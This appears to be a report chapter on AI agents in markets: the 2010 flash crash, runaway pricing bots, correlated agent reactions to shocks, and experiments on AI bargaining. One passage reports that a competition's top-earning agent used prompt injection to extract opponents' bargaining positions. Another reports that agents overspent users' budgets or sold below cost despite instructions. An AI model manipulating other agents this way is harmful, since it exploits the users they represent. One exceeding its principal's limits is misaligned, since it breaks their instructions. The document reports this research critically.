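Shoppers can avoid much of the problem by having their agents contact sellers and ignore unsolicited offers. Employers, landlords and people selling second-hand goods can't do this so easily, because they need strangers to write to them. They could ask for a small fee or deposit with each message, or insist on binding offers. The bicycle's owner, for example, could require a $20 deposit before negotiating, so anyone who invented ten buyers would have to put down $200.

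## What caused the 2010 flash crash, and could markets for goods have one?

A flash crash is a severe fall in prices that reverses within minutes. The best-known one hit US markets on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. Share indexes fell by 5–6% in under five minutes and recovered almost as quickly, and no news could explain either move. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, investigated the crash. Their staff published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

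The fall began in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades in Chicago and was worth about $55,000 that day. Traders constantly compare the E-mini's price with that of SPY, a New York fund that holds the shares in the index.

### Half an hour in May

Investors were nervous that morning about the Greek government's debts. Share prices slid and traders withdrew offers. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a fund manager that newspapers identified as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell further.

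A large seller can tell such a program to slow down when the price drops. This firm's only instruction was to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes on May 6. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours, when it used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time.

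| Time | What happened to the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of those contracts. The price falls by 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, and end up with only about 200 more. The price falls by another 1.7% |
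| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are down to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

The fall spread to the stock market when traders bought the cheap futures and sold SPY or individual shares. Many market makers' systems then stopped trading automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms came back with wider spreads, and many stayed out.

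Some investors had placed orders to sell at whatever price was available. With the real offers gone, these orders were matched with *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that market makers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in the consultancy Accenture traded for $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Other shares traded for $100,000.

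By 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that they let less extreme trades stand. Someone who sold $10,000 of shares at half price therefore still lost $5,000. Such losses were unusual, since more than 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price.

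### How volume sped up the selling

The program sold faster as the number of trades rose, and many of those trades were high-frequency traders trading the same contracts among themselves. Its own sales added to this trading, which made it sell faster.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before someone keeps it. Each minute's volume is then 10,000 plus *m* times 9% of the previous minute's volume. It settles at

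trades per minute = 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09 × *m*)

Even with the same number of people wanting to own the contracts, the program's selling rate depends on *m*, the number of times each contract changes hands. If whoever buys from the program keeps the contract, *m* is 1 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. When *m* is 6, it sells about 1,960 a minute, and when *m* is 10, it sells 9,000. When *m* is 12 or more, the rate has no ceiling, and the program keeps speeding up until it has nothing left to sell.

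During the crash and recovery, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level. A program that treats high volume as a sign of a liquid market will sell fastest when that sign is least reliable.

But the program's selling alone can't explain the fall. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it. It was selling about two and a half times as fast during the recovery as during the crash, but prices rose because buyers had returned.

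### The argument over blame

The regulators' staff treated the sale as the trigger and said the reactions of other programs turned it into a crash. Part of their explanation came from research by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reported in *The Flash Crash* (2010). The researchers had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the account on each side. They classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded the most from May 3 to May 5 while holding very little at any time.

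In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. These traders tend to take the last contracts available at a price just before the price moves. On a calm day, this only makes small price changes happen slightly sooner. During heavy selling, it uses up the remaining offers to buy and pushes the price down further.

The version that Kirilenko and colleagues later published in the *Journal of Finance* has a different emphasis. It compares high-frequency traders' buying and selling with price changes, second by second, and finds no significant change in the pattern while prices were falling, although the pattern for slower market makers did change. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on May 6 or on the days before, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the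 crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Kyle argues in a set of slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that the fast traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

The two versions are compatible. Traders can follow their usual habits and still make a fall worse, because the same habits have different effects when buyers are scarce. This is a problem for testing AI agents before release, since a test of one high-frequency trader on a calm day would have shown nothing wrong.

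The data company Nanex doubted that the sale was the trigger. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Nanex objected that the program had waited for buyers to accept its offers, so it couldn't have pushed the price down. But Menkveld and another economist, Bart Yueshen, obtained the seller's records and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. Kirilenko and colleagues cite this finding against Nanex.

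In 2015, US authorities blamed part of the crash on Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who had been spoofing the E-mini market. Sarao later admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book that day, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Hedgeweek reports that his fake orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell and that he cancelled them at 2:40 New York time.

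Aldrich and colleagues examined the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His orders were well above the current price, and they found that orders so far away have almost no effect on later prices, though they couldn't rule out that some trading program had reacted to his. He also cancelled his orders a minute before the steepest fall began, which makes it less likely that he was the main cause. At most, his orders might have frightened off some buyers beforehand.

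Menkveld and Yueshen pointed to a breakdown in the links between markets. Normally, traders keep the prices of the E-mini and SPY in line, so a large seller in Chicago can draw on buyers in New York. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices in different markets drifted apart just before the crash, leaving the seller with only local buyers. At one point E-minis were more than 1% cheaper than SPY. He and Menkveld estimate that the sale cost the fund manager between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2–6% of what it sold, which would place the firm that supposedly caused the crash among those it hurt most.

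Late data may also have contributed. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades arrived later and later as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling these trades as late, and prices recovered soon afterwards. Traders may have left because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, or the rush of trading may simply have caused the delays. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

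The sale remains the best-supported trigger. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which a sale of this kind, in an already thin market, produces a crash without any news. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes other simulations in which the fall is much smaller with either fewer high-frequency traders or a smaller sale. Crashes also followed very large sales before high-frequency trading existed. Kyle and Obizhaeva list several, including October 1987. But a trigger is only part of a cause, and Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

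### What a cascade needs

The events of May 6 suggest five ingredients that turn one sale into a cascade.

| Ingredient | On May 6 | In markets for goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that ignore price | The program sold at any price | Common in software that sets prices; less so in shopping agents, which usually have a spending cap |
| Similar reactions | Many firms' systems stopped at about the same time | Likely if many agents run on the same model |
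| Buyers free to withdraw | Nearly all offers to buy E-minis disappeared | Most buyers can wait, but so can most sellers |
| Quick resale or borrowing | Traders resold contracts within seconds | Rare for consumer goods, common for commodities |
| Links between markets | Traders carried the fall from futures to shares | Shops copy each other's prices |

A lack of buyers does less harm when sellers can wait. If nobody buys a television for twenty minutes, the shop doesn't cut the price. Accenture's shares could sell for a cent only because some investors had agreed in advance to accept any price. An agent with a minimum price can't sell below it. But an agent told to sell a bicycle today for whatever it will fetch would accept $5 if that were the only offer.

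Links between shops can spread a pricing mistake even when no trader passes it on. If one shop accidentally lists a $900 laptop for $90, and three others automatically match the lowest price, all four will sell it for $90. When people did the shopping, staff might have noticed the mistake before many orders came in, but agents that check prices constantly could buy the whole stock first. How far such accidents would affect people outside the agents' markets depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call permeability.

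### A textbook for $23 million

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a developmental biology textbook, for $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Used copies cost about $35. Eisen watched the listings for several days and found that once a day, one bookseller's software set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The rival's software then set its own price at about 1.2706 times that new price.

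Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 days. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody evidently noticed, and the next day the cheaper one cost $106.23. Eisen guessed that the seller with the higher price didn't have the book and planned to buy the other seller's copy if anyone placed an order.

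Each rule was reasonable on its own, but its only input was the other seller's price, and neither rule had an upper limit. In general, if each seller sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's, prices keep rising when the product of the two multiples is above 1 and keep falling when it is below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% halve the price in about 35 rounds. That takes five weeks at one round a day, long enough that somebody will probably step in, but only 35 seconds at one round a second.

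The textbook's price did almost no harm because nobody had to pay it. People could buy a used copy, and a shopping agent with a $100 spending cap would have ignored both listings. A downward price spiral would be worse for sellers, because buyers would accept a price that was too low. A minimum price would stop the fall, just as a maximum would have stopped the textbook's price from rising above, say, $200.

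### Why a fall in prices rarely forces anyone to sell

Most people buy a television to watch it. If the price falls 20% the next week, they may regret not waiting, but they don't sell the one they have. A used television also sells for much less than a new one, and selling it takes effort, so nobody can profit by buying one from a shop and reselling it a minute later.

Borrowing can turn a small fall in price into a larger one. Suppose a wholesaler owns $1 million of copper and has borrowed $800,000 to pay for it, and its lender won't allow the loan to exceed 80% of the copper's value. The price falls by 5%, so the copper is now worth $950,000 and the loan can be no more than $760,000. If the wholesaler has no spare cash, it has to sell copper to repay part of the loan. It has to sell $200,000 worth, not just $40,000, because every sale also reduces the stock that backs the loan. That leaves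 it with $750,000 of copper and a loan of $600,000.

A 5% fall therefore forces the wholesaler to sell about a fifth of its stock. If many wholesalers have similar loans, their sales lower the price further, which leads their lenders to demand more repayments. Agents could speed this up by selling within seconds of a lender's demand. A household that bought its television with a credit card owes the same amount whatever happens to the price of televisions.

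### Markets where supply can't grow quickly

Some markets for goods and services are more like an exchange. In those listed in the table, supply is roughly fixed for days or longer, and some buyers can resell what they bought.

| Market | What limits supply | Who can resell |
|---|---|---|
| Freight | Ships and lorries take months or years to build | Brokers who book space for other firms |
| Electricity | Power stations have a maximum output, and storage is limited | Energy traders, who may use borrowed money |
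| Computing | Data centres take months or years to build | Firms that have reserved more than they need |
| Travel | A hotel has a fixed number of rooms | Travel companies that buy rooms in bulk |
| Tickets | A venue has a fixed number of seats | Anyone, where the organiser allows it |

In these markets a sudden jump in prices is probably more likely than a crash. Suppose 105 firms want to hire 100 lorries this week. The price has to rise until five firms give up. If a 10% increase puts off only 1% of the firms, it would take an increase of about 50% to put off five. A small increase in demand can therefore raise the price a lot, and some of that demand might come from agents that book early because they see other agents doing so.

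Prices could fall afterwards. Many hotels let guests cancel for free, so giving up a room is as easy as selling a share. Suppose a town has 1,000 hotel rooms and expects 500 visitors for a conference. If every visitor's agent reserves two rooms while it looks for a better deal, the town appears full and prices go up. The night before the cancellation deadline, the agents give back 500 rooms and prices collapse. People already reserve extra rooms and cancel them on a small scale. Agents could do it for every trip because it takes them almost no time, and agents built on the same model may well cancel at the same hour.

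Electricity and some commodities already trade on exchanges, so the lessons of 2010 apply to them with little change. Markets for tickets and hotel rooms don't have the borrowing that forces people to sell. A reseller with 200 concert tickets may have to cut prices sharply on the afternoon of the concert, but this would happen even without AI agents, and it doesn't make tickets for other concerts cheaper.

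### When many agents read the same signal

Markets for consumer goods could have a different kind of cascade, in which buyers rush to stock up. Suppose a town has 10,000 households that each buy a bag of rice every 30 days. The shops sell about 333 bags a day and keep a week's supply, about 2,330 bags. One morning, a news report predicts a poor harvest. A tenth of the households use agents built on the same model, and each of these agents immediately buys two extra bags. Those 2,000 bags and the day's ordinary sales empty the shelves by evening. If the same households had bought their extra rice over a month, the shops would have sold about 400 bags a day and would have had time to order more.

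Agents for the other 9,000 households then also react to the empty shelves, ordering rice as soon as any arrives. Each order can be sensible, since a household that waits might go without. People behaved much the same way with toilet paper in 2020, but they heard the news at different times, had different views of it and had to go to the shop.

How alike agents are matters more than how many there are. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about as much as 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula for averaging forecasts shows what this means. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them are worth

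*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten to be worth 1.4, ρ must be about 0.68. At that correlation, even a million forecasters would be worth less than 1.5. A town with 1,000 shopping agents could similarly have something closer to one very large customer. Wang and Saxena also cite work in which more capable models acted more alike, so better agents won't necessarily bring more variety.

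A developer can also change the behaviour of many agents at once by updating the model they run on. One Google update changed which row of a page Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured. If a million shoppers had relied on that model, some sellers would have lost much of their trade overnight, even though their products and prices hadn't changed.

### What happened when language models traded shares

Wang and Saxena tested how language models react to shocks in a stock market. They first gave 108 descriptions of a market to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each one, the model owned 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. Some descriptions included a false negative headline about the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw it, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

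The models differed more when only the price had changed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one share worth $100. Up to 800 agents each owned 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, according to the probabilities measured in the earlier test. The other traders knew the share's true value and bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Wang and Saxena ran each version 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

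After the false headline, crashes became more common as the number of agents grew. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results.

The change is abrupt because the market can absorb only so many shares per second. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should lower the price by about 200 ÷ 80, or $2.50, and in the simulation the price fell 2.6%. Three hundred agents own only 90,000 shares, but they sell them within four minutes, at about 375 a second, which should lower the price by about $4.70. Random bunching lowers it further, because each agent sells all its shares in one order and some orders arrive close together. When 200 agents each split their sale into four orders, the market never crashed.

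The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents.

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Large ordinary sale | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Crash like the one in 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Luna's agents could start a crash but never made an existing one worse, because they didn't react to prices. DeepSeek's agents nearly doubled the size of a crash they hadn't started. The models also differed in how often they sold on false news. When shown two hoaxes that had moved real markets in 2013 and 2023, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news was unconfirmed, while DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold.

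Mixing the three models helped less than varying when the agents made decisions. With a mix of 200 agents, the market still crashed in 92% of runs after the headline, because all three models tended to sell in response. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, down from 100%. But 600 agents with varied intervals still caused a crash in 97% of runs.

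Forced selling caused the most damage. Wang and Saxena gave the agents an automatic order to sell after a 3% loss, a common precaution among investors. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their 3% limit. The copper wholesalers' lenders could have the same effect by forcing them to sell.

The simulated market was small, roughly like the market for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is only about 1% of the accounts that the US brokerage Robinhood had opened to AI agents by September 2026, although these accounts presumably don't all own the same share or use the same model.

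### From shares to rice

The measured decisions are this experiment's most relevant evidence about markets for goods. Different copies of a model, and even models from different companies, responded to one piece of news with nearly the same trade, at nearly the maximum size. Nothing about this behavior is specific to shares. An agent that sells a whole holding because of one headline might also buy a year's supply of rice because of one. But the models were told to trade shares, where selling quickly can be sensible, and they might react less strongly when buying groceries.

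The simulated prices carry over to markets for goods much less well. In the simulation, every order moved a single public price, whereas a shop usually keeps its price and runs out of stock. All the agents already owned shares they could sell, but most households have little to sell. The other traders knew the share was worth $100, which gave the price a level to return to. Nobody has such a reliable figure for a hotel room during a conference, and patient buyers still can't get more rice before the next delivery.

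Speed matters in markets for goods too. In the simulation, the outcome depended on how many shares arrived per second compared with how many the market could absorb. For a shop, the equivalent is how much extra stock customers want before the next delivery. A shop that restocks daily can cope with a run that would empty one that restocks weekly, and agents are less likely to cause a shortage if they order on different days than if they all order at once.

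A similar experiment for goods would give shopping agents a report of a shortage and record how much extra each one buys and when. It would also have to vary how many households have an agent, how many different models the agents run on, and whether each agent can see stock fall as the others buy. The most useful result would be the number of agents at which ordinary scheduled deliveries no longer meet demand.

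## What happened when AI agents bargained on both sides?

Most experiments on AI bargaining use imaginary goods, but in December 2025 Anthropic ran one with real belongings. For one week, AI agents bought and sold items on behalf of 69 of its employees in San Francisco, who then met to hand over the goods.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned, but employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay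 for such a service.

Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. The comparison between the models therefore rests on deals that agents agreed to but nobody carried out. Participants did not learn which market was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

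On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer in two markets, for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

People also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. In the real market, the average person took part in about five deals, as buyer or seller. Over five deals, using Haiku instead of Opus would cost a person about $13 in worse prices alone. Anthropic warns that this could be an overestimate, because Opus agents may have picked better opportunities.

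Most of that $13 would go to other employees. The extra deals could be a real gain, but Opus agents may have made them by getting to buyers before Haiku agents did. Both models competed in the same market, so the comparison can't show whether giving everyone Opus would have led to more deals in total.

### A loss that is hard to notice

The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to realise they had done worse. Employees rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could be due to chance.

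Anthropic also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. If each person had been equally likely to prefer either, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

With only 28 people, this test could easily miss a moderate preference for the better agent. But the employees could compare the results of four markets side by side, an advantage ordinary users would lack. A user whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 will probably never find out that another agent could have got $65.

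Hidden losses also weaken competition between the companies that supply agents, because people may stay for years with an agent that loses them $2.50 per deal if they don't notice the loss.

Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Some employees asked for hard bargaining, while others wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also started with asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining advantage of about $1 could have been chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

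The agents could follow unusual instructions. One employee asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout its negotiations. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues using their employer's money, so tough instructions might matter more in a market where the other side is trying hard to win.

### Overspent budgets and sales below cost

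An agent can also accept a deal that its user would have refused. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models on negotiations over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The agents had instructions not to buy above the budget or sell below the estimated cost.

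The models differed widely in skill. GPT-4.1 earned about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling the same products. The seller's model affected discounts more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was GPT-3.5, compared with only 2.6 points for changing the buyer's model when the seller was GPT-3.5.

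Zhu, Sun and colleagues then looked at 39 sales that the strong model DeepSeek-R1 and three weaker ones all completed. A buyer with a weak agent paid 1–2% more than one with a strong agent, and a seller with a weak agent received 7–14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the homes must have dominated these figures, which are little evidence about cheaper goods such as headphones.

Some agents broke their users' limits:

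| Model | Bought above the budget | Sold below wholesale cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Good bargaining didn't guarantee obedience. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary shopping, because the test included budgets that were deliberately too low. In one version, the buyer could spend only 80% of the wholesale cost. Any deal then had to break at least one side's limit, so the agents should have walked away. If the limits were true reservation prices, every such deal would also destroy surplus. When the budget was at least the retail price, no model overspent.

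Generous budgets led to a different mistake. Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets, sellers raised their prices towards those figures, and the agents paid more than the retail price. More often, agents with generous budgets accepted the first price within them. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets, or about $90 on a $1,000 laptop. Part of this gap is probably automatic, since a deal within a low budget requires a large discount.

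A user could respond by understating their budget to the agent. But like other lies to one's own agent, this can prevent a deal that both sides would have wanted. Some agents given low budgets in the experiment also kept asking for discounts after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

### The person behind the agent

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether people get similar deals when they all use the same AI model. Each person wrote one set of instructions for buying a used Toyota Camry and one for selling it, and AI agents followed these instructions as they haggled with each other. People could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. The buyer could get a car from a dealer for $22,000, and the seller could trade the Camry in for $18,000, so a deal created $4,000 of surplus.

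Everyone earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won, so differences in taste couldn't explain why some did better than others. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people bargained over the same car themselves.

A numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained about 63% of the variation in results, according to Imas and colleagues, and the writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%. The agents had no information about these characteristics, which must therefore have affected the results through the instructions. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those between human negotiators. Using a better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

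Project Deal seems to show the opposite, since the model mattered there and aggressive instructions didn't. This may be because Claude interviewed the employees, and their answers shaped the agents' instructions. A person who would have written a vague plan could still answer direct questions about prices, whereas people in the car experiment had to write the whole plan themselves. If this explanation is right, a good interview could reduce the disadvantage of people who are bad at instructing AI. Anthropic also tested only the effect of aggressiveness, so other differences in the instructions may have mattered.

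A competition among agents gives a better idea of which instructions work. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, and a later version, published in *PNAS* in 2026, covers more than 180,000 (MIT Sloan, 2026).

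Vaccaro and colleagues used another AI model to score how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents were friendly and sympathetic, and dominant ones were assertive and competitive. Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, which involved several issues, they also gained more on average and created more total value. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents gained less and dominant agents gained more.

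A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose each deal creates $100. A warm agent that closes 90% of its deals and keeps $45 from each earns an average of $40.50 per negotiation. A cold agent that closes 70% and keeps $55 earns $38.50. The cold agent earns more per completed deal, but its user earns less overall and more sales fail.

A later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* adds in its abstract that long conversations were typical of dominant agents and often ended without a deal. This is roughly what the theory of tough delegates predicts. But the competition didn't assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

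The agent that won the largest share for itself used *prompt injection*, which means sending another AI system hidden or misleading commands that it follows as if they were its own instructions. The agent got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions and then pressed them for better terms. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large firms. Tricks like prompt injection create no surplus, and they force everyone else to spend money on defences.

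The other agents rated their dealings with it among the worst in the competition. The agent with the best combined results instead planned its negotiation step by step before starting and hid the plan from the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both total value and its own share.

### Keeping control of the agent

Most shopping agents still ask their users to approve a purchase. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how different degrees of control affect bargaining by having 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, and only that player knew what most of the chips were worth to them. If blue chips are worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both can gain when the second buys them from the first.

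Each group played three games, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each:

- An advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on the move the player had planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or veto it.

On every turn, players could also ignore the AI and make their own move.

In an earlier experiment with the same game, people without AI captured 53.7% of the possible surplus. Groups with access to the delegate did 8.4 percentage points better, while the advisor and the coach made almost no difference. The delegate's advantage is uncertain. On its own, it would be statistically significant, with a 3% probability of a difference at least that large if the delegate had no effect, but the probability rises to 10% after adjusting for the study's comparison of three kinds of help.

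Players who never let the delegate make an offer also did well, gaining 21.6% more than players in games without AI and slightly more than players who used the delegate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the delegate's larger and more valuable offers benefited everyone in the group. But this result wasn't statistically significant either, and better bargainers may have been more likely to refuse help. Still, there is no sign here that the agents exploited people who bargained for themselves.

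The advisor's offers were about as good as the delegate's, but players often didn't use them. They made nearly half of their offers in the advisor games without asking for advice. When they did ask, they changed 29% of the suggested offers, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Coaching had even less influence. Players left about 70% of their offers unchanged after reading the comments.

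The time limit may have made control look worse than it is. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the AI took about ten of those to respond, which left less time to review its advice. Someone choosing a flat could spend a whole weekend reviewing advice before making an offer.

People still preferred to stay in control. When asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 44% chose the advisor, 19% chose the delegate, and 21% wanted no AI. This preference may be reasonable, because nobody had told them that the AI was good at the game, and delegating meant trusting it completely, with no way to veto a bad move.

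The experiment also doesn't show that complete automation would be best. Players with access to the delegate used it for only about half of their offers, and their groups captured about 62% of the possible surplus. In simulated games where AI made every move, the figure was 59.5%. Both estimates are too uncertain to show a clear difference.

Older models had also done about as well as people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the medium version of the game, language models from 2024 captured up to 62% of the possible surplus and people captured 59%. A conventional program designed for the game captured up to 80%. It used each accepted or rejected offer to work out what the other players probably valued. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore be a poor choice for narrow, repetitive deals.

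### More surplus, less equally divided

Agents can increase the total surplus while dividing it less equally. Suppose a bicycle sale would create $100 of surplus, but the buyer and the owner agree only half the time. When they do, they split it evenly, so each gains $25 on average. With agents they always agree, but the buyer's agent bargains better and gets the buyer $70. The owner's share falls from 50% to 30%, yet the owner's average gain rises from $25 to $30. If the buyer got $80 instead, the owner would gain only $20 and be worse off than before, even though the average total surplus would still have doubled.

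Experiments that compare a strong agent with a weak one can't show which of these cases applies, because the weak side might otherwise bargain without an agent or not bargain at all. Project Deal, for example, measured how much worse people did with Haiku than with Opus, but not how they would have done selling their belongings themselves.

In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, stronger models captured more of the possible surplus, but which company made a model predicted how the surplus was split better than the model's strength did. Researchers therefore need to measure the total and the split separately. The table shows the buyer's share when three leading models bargained with each other and with copies of themselves.

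| Seller's agent | GPT-5.2 buying | Gemini 3 Pro buying | Qwen3-Max buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

A seller facing a Gemini buyer kept 46% of the surplus when GPT-5.2 bargained for it but only 21% when Qwen3-Max did. All three models almost always reached a deal, and each pair of different models captured at least 95% of the possible surplus. A company that checked only whether its agent closed profitable deals would therefore miss this difference in the seller's share.

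No model was best at everything. Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller, but as a buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller, it got a better result than either of the other models. How a model bargains may also change when a company updates it or someone rewrites its instructions. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to exchanging numbers instead of messages, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini.

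When one side was under more pressure to settle, the agents split the surplus more equally than theory predicted. When the buyer was under much more pressure than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the surplus instead of the predicted 13%. When the seller was under more pressure, the buyer got 71% instead of 91%. Someone who needs to sell quickly might therefore do better with such an agent than theory suggests.

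The agents lost little of the possible surplus through failed deals. Most of the loss came from ordering a poor quantity in deals that still made money for both sides. With the delay costs Liang and Xu gave the agents, waiting used up another 21–34% of the possible surplus.

### Which results come from older models?

Much of this evidence comes from old models. The negotiation competition used a model from 2024. *The Automated but Risky Game* tested models from early 2025 or earlier, while Project Deal and *Choose Your Agent* used models from later in 2025. Even the newest models Liang and Xu tested were about a year old by December 2026.

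Newer models make far fewer deals that lose money for one side. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain with a copy of itself, two older models made nearly all such deals.

| Model | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% |
| Three mid-range models, including GPT-5-mini | 0.6% |
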